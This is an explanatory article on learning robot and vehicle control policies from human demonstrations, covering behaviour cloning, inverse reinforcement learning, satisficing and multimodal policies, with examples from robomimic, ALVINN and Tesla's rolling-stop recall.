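# Learning control policies from human demonstrations when the experts' standards are incomplete or inconsistent

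## What learning from recorded demonstrations involves

Learning from demonstrations builds a controller for a robot, vehicle or other machine from recordings of people doing the task. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the person doing the task is called a demonstrator, or an operator if they steer a robot remotely. Training on the recordings produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the machine observes to the action it takes. The policy is now usually a neural network. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the accompanying observation.

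Learning from demonstrations is appealing because nobody has to write down what good performance is. This is also its main weakness, because the policy can learn the demonstrators' criteria only from what they did. An implicit standard is a criterion that shows in behaviour but isn't written down. Implicit standards may be incomplete, if some situation or criterion never comes up in the recordings. They may also be inconsistent, if the same demonstrator or different demonstrators handle similar situations differently.

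### Why copy an expert

Many tasks are easier to show than to specify. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative to learning from demonstrations, a machine tries actions and strengthens those that earn a numerical reward, which somebody has to write. The newsletter Understanding AI, in a 2026 series on robots, describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot to hammer a nail. They could not get it to work by rewarding only overall success, since a robot that moves at random may never hit the nail and so never earn a reward. Graded rewards for intermediate steps worked after 50 hours of training, but the technique was awkward. When the researchers also supplied 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the hammering looked better.

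There is less reason to learn from demonstrations where trial and error works well on its own. Makers of humanoid robots, for example, generally teach walking by reinforcement learning in simulation. Handling objects is harder to simulate and score, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) adds that engineers would struggle to design the detailed movements for every object and situation. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, also mentions that demonstrations can make learning safer, because a robot that starts from an expert's behaviour has less need to explore.

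### From a recording to a policy

In a common test problem, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a peg. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six operators do this 50 times each: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The 300 recordings are part of robomimic, a public collection that *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) and other recent papers use as a benchmark.

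The operator watches a video stream in a browser and steers the arm with a smartphone, sometimes from thousands of miles away. Each recording runs at 20 steps a second, and each step pairs an observation with an action. The observation gives the position and orientation of the gripper and of the nut, and the positions of the gripper's fingers (in a harder version, camera images replace the exact data on the nut). The action is seven numbers: three for the shift of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Written out in order, the steps form a trajectory,

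$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The experienced pair needed 185 steps on average, a little over nine seconds. The inexperienced pair needed 357. Together the 300 recordings yield about 80,000 pairs of observation and action.

Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary prediction problem. Let $D$ be the set of pairs, and let $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ be the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

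$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(o,a) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

Suppose the only choice is whether to close the gripper, and the operator closed it. A policy that gave closing a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that step. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a confident wrong prediction produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

For continuous actions $\pi_\theta$ is a probability density. If it is a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a predicted action $\mu_\theta(o)$, then

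$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = \frac{\lVert a - \mu_\theta(o) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

and minimising the loss amounts to minimising the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action. This is why *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that drive among pedestrians, can give the cloning loss in two forms, log-likelihood for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Mandlekar and colleagues state the squared form too, but their policies for human data mostly output a mixture of five bell curves, which can put probability on several distinct actions at once.

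Their strongest cloning policy on the full set of nut recordings was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. They trained it on ten-step stretches from 90% of the recordings, then let it run on its own with the nut in new starting positions. It placed the nut within the 25-second limit in 78% of attempts, counting each training run at its best point.

Even when the data are good, a policy that predicts the recorded actions well can perform the task poorly, because the loss does not measure whether the nut ends up on the peg. The recordings carry a success signal, but cloning does not use it. When Mandlekar and colleagues picked the version of a policy with the lowest loss on the held-out recordings, or simply the last version, its success rate fell short of the best version's by 10% to 100%.

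### ALVINN and the flight simulator

Papers often trace behaviour cloning to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, and cite the first paper on it, from 1988. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained that first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of human driving, pairing each image with the curve that would bring the van back to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. At that point he only proposed learning from a human driver, and he warned that the training would have to include recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

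The proposal became a working system by 1991. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau) describes a network that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had five hidden units and 30 output units, which ranged from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove at about four miles an hour for about five minutes while the network trained on each image and the driver's steering at the time. Afterwards the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen.

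The driver kept to the middle of the road and so never demonstrated how to return to it. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each image sideways by 14 different amounts and corrected the steering direction to match. The driver also sometimes steered wrongly, so Pomerleau replaced part of the stored training set at random with new images to keep bad examples from accumulating.

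In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) did something similar with a simulated aircraft. They altered a flight simulator to log a human pilot's actions and fed the log to an induction program, which produced a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a control action. They then turned the tree into autopilot code and used it to fly the simulated aircraft. The autopilot had to follow a strictly defined flight plan, so the goal was explicit and the recordings only had to show how to reach it. Most later robot work relies on demonstrations for more than this.

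### Collecting demonstrations in 2026

ALVINN could learn from five minutes of driving because each of its networks learned only one kind of road. Companies that want a single robot to do general household or factory work need far more data, and existing collections of recordings are much too small. According to Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours.

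Remote operation of a real robot is still widespread. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), its main advantage is that the recorded movements are ones the robot can actually make. But every hour of recording takes a robot and a person, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. He steers robot arms to pour it and put the pot back, checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again. His employer charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data.

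Cheaper equipment records demonstrations without a robot. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means roughly "For 120 yuan a day, I teach robots", lists hand-held grippers that record a person's movements and head-mounted cameras that film the work from the worker's viewpoint. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one company, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, or some 40 hours each. A film of someone washing up contains no robot commands and no measurement of grip or force, so these hours are not directly comparable with hours of robot operation, and developers have to convert the film before a policy can learn actions from it.

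Thousands of people contribute demonstrations to this industry, mostly without seeing one another work, so the process is unlike an apprentice copying a master. Micro1 encourages its contractors to experiment with what they film. The founder of another supplier told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable, and TMTPost describes review and filtering before training. The policy therefore reflects the reviewers' idea of a good recording as well as the demonstrators'.

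### Four faults that look alike

A pool of recordings can have at least four separate problems, which call for different remedies. The nut and the peg can illustrate all of them, though the robomimic data give direct evidence on only some. Mandlekar and colleagues discuss differences in proficiency and strategy together as demonstration quality, a grouping that is too coarse for many purposes.

Take clumsy execution first. The operator knows what a good placement would be and fails to produce it: the gripper closes on air, or the nut strikes the peg and needs a second approach. More practice would cure this, and the operator would agree that the recording is poor. Much of what separates the inexperienced operators from the experienced ones is simply slowness, as Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, found when they gave the finished policies more time.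 With 100 recordings from the inexperienced pair, a policy placed the nut in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and in 52% within 100 seconds. For the experienced pair the figures were 55% and 57%. (On a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time closed much less of the gap.)

Slowness is harder to interpret, however. Even in attempts that succeeded with a single sustained grasp, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long from grasp to placement, so dropped nuts and repeated grasps do not fully explain the difference. The operators may have lacked control of the phone, or they may have been careful on purpose, in which case the recordings reflect a preference for caution over speed rather than clumsiness. A trajectory alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

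Operators can also differ in style while working equally well. For example, one may grip a nut from the near side and another from the far side, though both place it cleanly and neither objects to the other's method. Demonstrations that contain several distinct actions for the same situation are called multimodal. They cause trouble when pooled, because a policy that predicts a single action may choose a position between the two grips and achieve neither. A result from Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. With 40 recordings in each training set, policies trained on one experienced operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both experienced operators together (95% interval about 1.2 to 2.7), and neither operator's recordings were poor training data on their own. The experiment does not show whether the operators differed only in style or also in what they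 were aiming for.

Demonstrators with conflicting standards disagree about the aim. Suppose one operator lets the nut knock against the peg and slide into place because that is quick, while another regards any contact before the final drop as a mistake. Each would mark down the other's recording. The same conflict can arise within one person who is strict in the morning and hurried by evening. Somebody has to decide whether knocking the peg is acceptable, and neither practice nor a closer look at the trajectories will settle that. The robomimic benchmark cannot detect such a conflict because it scores an attempt as a success once the nut is on the peg, however it got there.

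Demonstrations can also leave standards out. In these recordings, the nut always starts within a small square region of the table. If no operator ever faced a nut hanging over the table's edge, the recordings would not show how to handle one. Similarly, ALVINN's driver never strayed from the middle of the road, so the recordings did not show how to return to it. Such situations matter more than their rarity in the recordings suggests, because a policy's small errors can carry it into situations that its demonstrators avoided. Recordings can also lack a criterion. A simulated peg does not break, so operators have little reason to show how much force is too much, and a policy trained on their recordings would not have learned to limit its force on a fragile part.

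### What the assumption of one good expert buys

Imitation learning typically assumes that the demonstrations come from a single expert who acts consistently and optimally, or nearly so. Each kind of fault in the demonstrations violates a different one of these assumptions.

If the expert's actions are near-optimal, a policy that matches them will perform well without needing a reward. But a copied policy also tends to do no better than the expert. Paul Christiano writes in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that a related method, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, can never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk its features can measure. Clumsy demonstrations lower the level a copied policy can reach. The loss gives each step of a fumbled grasp the same weight as a step of a clean one, and fumbling takes more steps. In the nut recordings,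 the two inexperienced demonstrators supplied a third of the demonstrations but about 44% of the training pairs, estimated from average length. The two experienced demonstrators supplied about 23% of the training pairs.

Consistency buys two things that are easy to confuse. One is that each observation has a single right action, so that a policy may output one action and squared error will do. Differing styles break this while leaving near-optimality intact, and a more flexible policy, such as the mixture of bell curves, is at least the right sort of repair. The other is that all the recordings serve the same aim, so that adding more of them always adds evidence about the same thing. Conflicting standards break that, and flexibility does not restore it: a policy that faithfully reproduces both operators will knock the peg some of the time, which one of them considers wrong. (People can also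 look inconsistent when they are not. An operator may act on something seen a few seconds earlier, which the current observation does not contain. A policy with memory can pick up some of this.)

Developers who rely on an expert's skill usually also assume, almost without noticing, that the recordings show what to do in every situation the policy reaches. Missing standards undermine only this second assumption, about coverage. An expert can be consistent and highly skilled yet never have encountered a jammed nut while being recorded. Using better experts does not fix this problem and may even make it worse, since a very good operator seldom jams the nut and so seldom shows how to free it.

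## Inferring an expert's standards from what the expert does

A cloned policy extends the demonstrators' actions to new situations but does not represent their reasons. An operator who was never recorded freeing a jammed nut presumably still has criteria for how to do it, such as not bending the peg. If someone could recover those criteria from the recordings, a machine could apply them in situations the recordings don't cover.

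Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an expert's standards by finding a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the usual reasons for inferring a reward function: it is often much shorter than the policy it leads to, it carries over better to new environments, and a machine that optimises it might do better than the person it came from.

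### Choices as evidence of a reward

Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k f_k(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $f_k$ a feature such as seconds of delay, and $w_k$ the weight that the expert gives to it. Early methods looked for the weights under which the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

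Feature matching avoids having to find the weights. If a policy's average total for every feature equals that of the demonstrations, its average reward must equal theirs, because the same unknown weights multiply both sets of totals. This also explains Christiano's remark that such a method never outperforms the expert. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) object in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* that the guarantee holds only on average. A demonstrator may want more on some occasions than on others, and a policy with matching average totals can still fall short on any one occasion.

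Experts also make mistakes, so a method needs some model of how they choose. The usual one is noisy rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the sum runs over all available actions $a'$. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the expert can expect after taking $a$ in $s$, measured by the expert's own standard. $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With only two actions, the log odds of choosing the first over the second is $\beta$ times the first action's value minus the second's, that is, $\beta\,(Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2))$.

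### A driver at an empty junction

Suppose a driver comes to an empty junction with a stop sign 100 times and rolls past the sign 90 times. A full stop would cost three seconds. Let each second of delay count as −1, and let $c$ be the penalty that the driver privately attaches to breaking the rule, in the same units. Then $Q(\text{stop}) = -3$ and $Q(\text{roll}) = -c$, so

$$\ln\frac{90}{10} = \beta\,(3 - c).$$

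The left side is about 2.2. The same record then gives different values of $c$ depending on $\beta$, which is how reliably we assume the driver chooses. If $\beta$ is 1, $c$ is 0.8, so the driver minds breaking the rule about as much as waiting 0.8 seconds. If $\beta$ is 2, $c$ is 1.9. If $\beta$ is 0.5, $c$ is −1.4, which would mean that the driver enjoys breaking the rule.

Watching the same driver at other junctions helps. The three readings give different predictions for a junction where stopping costs only one second:

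| $\beta$ | Penalty $c$ for breaking the rule | Rolls if a stop costs 3 seconds | Rolls if a stop costs 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.4 | 90% | 77% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 90% | 14% |

The scale of the rewards remains ambiguous however many junctions we observe. If we double every reward, so that the penalty is 2 for a second of delay and 1.6 for breaking the rule, and halve $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, every product $\beta Q$ stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. (The table avoids this by fixing the penalty for a second of delay at 1.) Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as unproblematic, since rescaling does not change which outcomes the driver prefers, but it matters when comparing people. Observed choices cannot distinguish a driver who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully, so any estimate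 of who is more skilled needs some way to fix the scale.

Systematic errors cause more trouble than random ones. For example, a driver might roll through a stop sign every time because a branch hides it. The model has no term for the branch, so it infers that the driver is indifferent to the rule, and each further pass makes that estimate look more certain.

### Does simplicity settle the matter?

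Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect knowledge of a person's policy does not determine the person's reward function, so further observation cannot help. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Any reward function fits the observed policy $\pi$, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

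Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behavior does not rule out absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes the pair out. Some absurd pairs are very short by this measure. For example, the rolling driver might want nothing and merely have habits. He might want only to do, at each instant, exactly what he does, or he might detest doing exactly that and always pick what he detests most. Each of these pairs amounts to the policy plus a line or two of code. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the absurd pairs are all close to the minimum length.

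The other half of the argument is that a sensible account would be longer. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to say which of a person's habits are mistakes, but answers to that differ across cultures, and even one person's answers change over time. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this half as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. If it is right, a preference for short programs counts against the sensible account.

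The conjecture is the weaker half of the argument. A sensible account may be long, and may contain information that the policy lacks, without being longer than the shortest program that generates the policy. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might be one that describes a creature pursuing what it wants imperfectly. In that case the absurd accounts would be longer, if only slightly. The argument may also prove too much. One can split the history of the universe into an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

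Both points can be answered. In physics, any split between laws and starting conditions will do if it predicts the right events, but a machine meant to serve the driver has to separate the driver's aims from the driver's errors. The pair with both signs reversed describes a driver who wants delays and collisions and is as bad at getting them as the real driver is good at avoiding them. It fits equally well and is almost exactly as short as the sensible account. The minus signs make it a little longer, but a couple of symbols is a weak basis for choosing between a standard and its opposite.

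The dispute is less pressing for robot builders than it sounds, because nobody searches through all possible programs, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can perform well on well-specified problems. Even after the replies, though, the inferred standards depend heavily on the assumption about how the expert errs, and builders cannot fully check that assumption against the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and add that people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's aims.

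A richer model of the expert at least makes these assumptions explicit. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) proposes a framework for describing recorded decisions that can represent biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment as well as suboptimal actions. Suppose a doctor orders fewer brain scans for suspected dementia than her colleagues do. A method that infers only a reward would infer that she weighs the drawbacks of scans more heavily. But she may share her colleagues' standard and wrongly believe that dementia is rare among her patients. Correct figures would change her decisions if this belief was the cause, but would do little if she had a different standard. To distinguish the two explanations from the records alone, an analyst would need cases in which they lead to different decisions.

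### What experts never do

It can be easier to infer what experts rule out than how they weigh competing aims. Constraint inference assumes that the reward is at least roughly known, and infers prohibitions from actions that experts avoid even though those actions would have increased the reward.

Suppose drivers could save ten seconds by cutting across the forecourt of a petrol station. With $\beta$ at 0.3 per second, noisy rationality predicts that a driver with no objection would cut across 95% of the time. Without a prohibition, the chance that nobody does so on three drives is about 1 in 9,000, so three such drives are strong evidence that the drivers treat the forecourt as off limits. At another junction, the forecourt route is 20 seconds slower. A driver with no objection would take it about once in 400 drives, so 200 drives without a case would be unremarkable and would favour a prohibition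 by only 1.6 to 1.

The recordings therefore contain no evidence of a limit that never constrained the expert, such as the maximum force in the nut recordings. When a limit does constrain the expert, the recordings show only that it lies between the hardest push anyone used and the gentlest unused push that would have earned more reward. Mistakes in the reward given to the method can also make it infer false rules. For example, if the reward ignores bumpiness, drivers who avoid the forecourt because it is bumpy would appear to be obeying a rule. A person who takes over from a running policy as it nears a limit provides some of the missing evidence.

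### Aiming for what the demonstrator would accept

Noisy rationality still assumes that the expert is trying to do as well as possible. According to Herbert Simon's 1956 theory of satisficing, people facing hard decisions often settle for something acceptable. Shah and colleagues build their method on this idea. A beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily, but in one piece, may be content with that. The recording then shows a level of performance that the beginner accepts, and the policy should be trained to exceed it.

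Nobody knows how the beginner weighs jerkiness against speed, so the method tries to do better on every feature at once. Each feature $f_k$ is a cost, totalled over an attempt, and the training signal measures how far the policy's attempt $\xi$ is from beating a demonstration $\tilde{\xi}$ across the board:

$$\text{subdom}_\alpha(\xi, \tilde{\xi}) = \sum_k \big[\alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde{\xi})) + 1\big]_+ .$$

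The brackets $[x]_+$ mean $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $1/\alpha_k$ is the margin by which the policy has to beat the demonstration on feature $k$. Suppose a demonstration scores 2 for distance from the landing pad and 3 for spin, where lower is better, and both $\alpha_k$ equal 1. An attempt that scores 0.5 and 3.2 adds nothing to the sum for distance but 1.2 for spin, so landing much closer to the pad does not make up for spinning slightly more. If the attempt's spin score falls to 2, the sum is zero, and the attempt has a lower weighted total than the demonstration, whatever positive weights the demonstrator gives the two features.

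Reinforcement learning trains the policy in a simulator, lowering this quantity without estimating the weights. Once the policy beats a demonstration by the margin on every feature, that demonstration stops influencing it, so nobody has to label poor demonstrations to exclude them. The number of demonstrations that still influence the policy gives a guarantee about new ones under certain conditions, including that they come from the same source. If 20 out of 100 still influence it, the policy should on average beat about 80% of new demonstrations on every feature.

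Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, each with 100 demonstrations from a mediocre trained policy. They measured acceptability as how often an attempt matches or beats a demonstration on every feature, divided by how often one demonstration does the same against another. The main version of the method scored between 1.03 and 2.64 on the five tasks. Behaviour cloning scored close to zero on four and 8.73 on the fifth. Another established method, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, scored 6.40 and 3.99 on two tasks, higher than any version of the new method, and zero on two others. The new method's advantage was therefore more consistent scores, on a measure very close to the one it optimises. The demonstrators were also computer policies, so the test does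 not show whether a person would have accepted the results.

In one further test, non-expert players supplied the demonstrations by landing the spacecraft with a game controller, and they averaged 173 points. The main version of the new method earned 193. Cloning earned −75, and the other established methods did worse. But four variants of the new method fell far short of the players, with averages ranging from 6 to −487, so the success depended on details of the design.

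An acceptable attempt can still be a bad one. With the computer-generated landing demonstrations, a variant that learned its own cost features had the highest acceptability of any method (2.24), but its average score was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. Such a gap can arise because costs add up over time. In an example from Shah and colleagues, each step costs 10 until the attempt succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and an attempt that fails after three steps costs only 30.

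If the experts' standards conflicted, the pressure to change the policy here would never go away. Suppose one driver rolls through the junction and another stops, and the features are delay and rule-breaking. To satisfy both, a policy would have to be as quick as the first driver and as law-abiding as the second, which is impossible at a stop sign.

### One intended policy behind noisy actions

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, do not infer a reward. They assume that all the demonstrators are trying to show the same policy and that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error, $a = a^* + \epsilon$. Ordinary cloning reproduces the recorded $a$, including the error, whereas their method lets the policy choose an action that nobody demonstrated if it is close to the recorded one.

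Around each recorded action the method draws a region $C(s,a)$ of radius $\Delta$, which contains the actions that the person might have meant. The loss for one recorded pair is

$$-\sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \hat{\pi}_\theta(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\hat{\pi}_\theta$ is the same policy with its probabilities rescaled to sum to one inside the region. The loss is small when the policy puts nearly all its probability inside the region and concentrates it on one action there. It does not matter which action that is.

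The neighbouring data settle the choice. Suppose two recordings of almost the same situation show steering values of 0.3 and 0.5, and $\Delta$ is 0.2. Any value from 0.3 to 0.5 lies in both regions. Squared error would pull the prediction to the average, 0.4, but this method lets the policy choose any value in that range. Since neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, the policy will usually settle on an action that also suits nearby situations. At $\Delta = 0$ the method is ordinary cloning. If $\Delta$ is very large, the method accepts any confident policy, however little it resembles the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling actions to a standard size and then using values between 0.2 and 0.5, with larger values for less skilled teachers. They admit that this choice is a heuristic and that too large a $\Delta$ can make the policy worse than ordinary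 cloning.

Twenty students demonstrated three simulated tasks and played air hockey through a robot arm. The tests also used the robomimic recordings of six operators moving a can. The new method improved on ordinary cloning by 10% at a simulated road junction, 39% in balancing a pole, 21% in moving the can and 2,370% in a car-racing game. The last figure is probably due more to how badly ordinary cloning drove than to how well the new method did. The new method also usually did best when artificial errors were added to perfect demonstrations, but a method that favours the most common action sometimes beat it when the demonstrator mostly acted perfectly and occasionally erred at random.

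In the air hockey task, each student steered the arm with a joystick for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play, training and testing each method 50 times. Their policies hit the puck more often than those of all three rival methods and took less time per hit. They did not move the arm a shorter distance per hit than the policies of one rival, which estimates how expert the demonstrations are in each situation, but that rival's policies mostly kept the arm near its starting position and often missed. The comparison with this rival was somewhat unfair, because the original version of the method is given the identity of the person who made each recording and the tested version was not.

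The results support the method where the demonstrators share an intention, as they presumably did when students were all asked to hit a puck. The method cannot test whether they do. Sagheb and Losey expect a policy trained on demonstrators with different goals to collapse to one of those goals, and they suggest sorting the recordings by intention first. The method also cannot correct errors that everyone makes. If all the drivers roll through the junction, nothing in the data indicates that they should stop, and the method infers that they intended to roll through more smoothly. Sagheb and Losey also warn that numerically close actions can differ in meaning. A car that crosses the line at 4 miles an hour is close in speed to one that has stopped, but it has broken the law.

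### The rolling stop in Tesla's cars

Some Tesla cars rolled through stop signs, apparently by design rather than because they had learned to from human drivers. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the "rolling stop" as a designed function of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software and does not mention learning from drivers.

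The function let a car pass without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles an hour, through a junction where every approach had a stop sign. It worked only if it was enabled in the settings, the car was already below that speed, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility also had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

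So someone at Tesla had written down a standard for when rolling through a stop sign is acceptable, and it was probably stricter than many drivers' own. Tesla released the function in October 2020. It met the regulator, NHTSA, twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January, the day after the second meeting, to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function, but NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall listed failing to stop at a stop sign as a safety risk.

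Tesla's software later began to learn from human drivers. InsideEVs reported that Elon Musk said at a demonstration of version 12 that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, and that it trained on video from Tesla cars and mimicked human drivers. According to Fortune (2025), a single neural network replaced hand-written commands for motorway driving at the end of September 2024, and city driving had changed over earlier that year. These reports do not establish whether any later version learned to roll through stop signs, or how Tesla selected the drivers whose video it used.

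The change makes such a standard harder to inspect and correct. In 2022 the regulator could discuss the function's operating conditions with Tesla, and Tesla could switch the function off with a software update. If a network had learned from drivers to roll through stops, engineers would first have to work out when it does so. The drivers' recordings might not help much, because engineers could find a rule such as the 30-mile-an-hour condition in them only if they included faster roads where the same drivers stopped. To remove the behavior, engineers would then have to change the training or add a separate rule.

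Regulators have been considering the question since before version 12 reached customers. Teslarati, citing Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars may imitate human habits that blur traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. In Europe, Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of safety data on the supervised version of the software, lists neural-network learning first among the incompatibilities with R171.01, a United Nations regulation on driver assistance.

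## What a policy learns when its demonstrators disagree

Demonstrators do the same task in different ways, whether they are drivers at a stop sign or operators picking up a nut. A policy trained on their pooled recordings can perform better than any of them, but it can also do something none of them would have done. The result depends on how the policy represents its predictions and chooses among them, and on why the demonstrators differed.

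### Averaging

Suppose a box lies in the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer left around it, a steering value of −1, and half steer right, a value of +1. If the policy outputs a single value $m$ and training minimises squared error, the average loss at this spot is

$$\tfrac12 (m+1)^2 + \tfrac12 (m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1.$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0$, which sends the car into the box. Passing the box on either side has a loss of 2, twice as high. More recordings from the same drivers would not help, since they would only bring the estimate closer to 0. If 70% of the drivers went right, the policy would output 0.4. The mean of the demonstrated actions always minimizes squared error, even if no one took that action.

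A policy that outputs one bell curve of adjustable width does little better. The best-fitting curve is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so driving straight on is still the most likely action. About 38% of steering values drawn from it lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) tests conflicting demonstrations in a maze where a simulated robot must pass above or below a large obstacle. A scripted demonstrator supplied 100 runs, choosing a side at random each time. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed in all 100 trials, because the upward and downward movements averaged to zero and the robot got stuck at the fork. There was only one demonstrator, but as Datta and colleagues point out, the data look the same whether one person varies or several people differ.

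Averaging does no harm when the average action also works. If one driver takes a bend at 28 miles an hour and another at 32, 30 is fine. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes a less clear case. To fetch a nut, one operator moves the gripper across the table and then down, while another moves it down and then across, and neither is aware of making a choice. The average is a diagonal path, which works unless something is in the way.

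### Representing more than one action

The usual repair is to let the policy predict a distribution with several peaks. A mixture policy adds up several bell curves:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_k w_k(o)\, N\big(a;\, \mu_k(o), \sigma_k(o)\big),$$

where $w_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the weight, centre and width of curve $k$, and the network computes all of them from the observation $o$. At the box, two equally weighted curves of width 0.1 can sit at −1 and +1. They give each demonstrated action a density of about 2.0, against 0.24 under the best single curve, and practically nothing to driving straight on. The loss is the negative logarithm of this density, so training now favours the two peaks. A developer has to fix the number of curves in advance, however, and may not know how many ways people have of doing the task.

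Some policies instead divide the range of actions into bins and predict a probability for each. Implicit behaviour cloning learns a score called an energy, $E(o,a)$, for every pair of observation and action, and then searches for an action with low energy. Several actions can have low energy at once, but the method needs more computation. In the maze, a policy of this kind got past the fork but failed all 100 trials. Datta and colleagues had added wind that was absent from the demonstrations. The wind pushed the robot to the top of a corridor, and the policy had no example of how to get back.

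Diffusion policies borrow a technique from image generation. In training, the developer adds random noise to a demonstrated action and has a network predict the clean action from the noisy one. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. The network can learn by squared error and still keep the two sides apart, because it averages only over demonstrated actions that could have produced the current noisy value. For the box, if that value is $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best prediction of the clean action is

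$$\tanh(x/\sigma^2).$$

With $x = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the prediction is 0.29, which hardly favours either side. For the same $x$, the prediction rises to 0.83 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and nearly 1 at $\sigma = 0.3$. A slight lean in the initial noise, here to the right, therefore grows into a definite turn in the same direction.

### Changing sides halfway

Passing the box takes many steps, and a good distribution at each step does not guarantee a good path. If the policy chose left or right at random with even odds at every step, ten choices in a row would all agree only once in 512 attempts. In practice the car soon drifts off centre, and most recordings from that position go the same way. Before then, the observation does not yet show which way the car is going, and wavering between sides can use up the room needed to turn.

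Many recent policies predict a chunk of actions, say the next ten, and carry them out before predicting again. If some demonstrators go left around a box and others go right, such a policy chooses a side once per chunk. Its action distribution still needs several peaks, because training with squared error would average the left and right paths into a path straight into the box. Longer chunks give the policy fewer chances to change sides, but they also slow its reactions, since the robot does not respond to new observations until the chunk ends.

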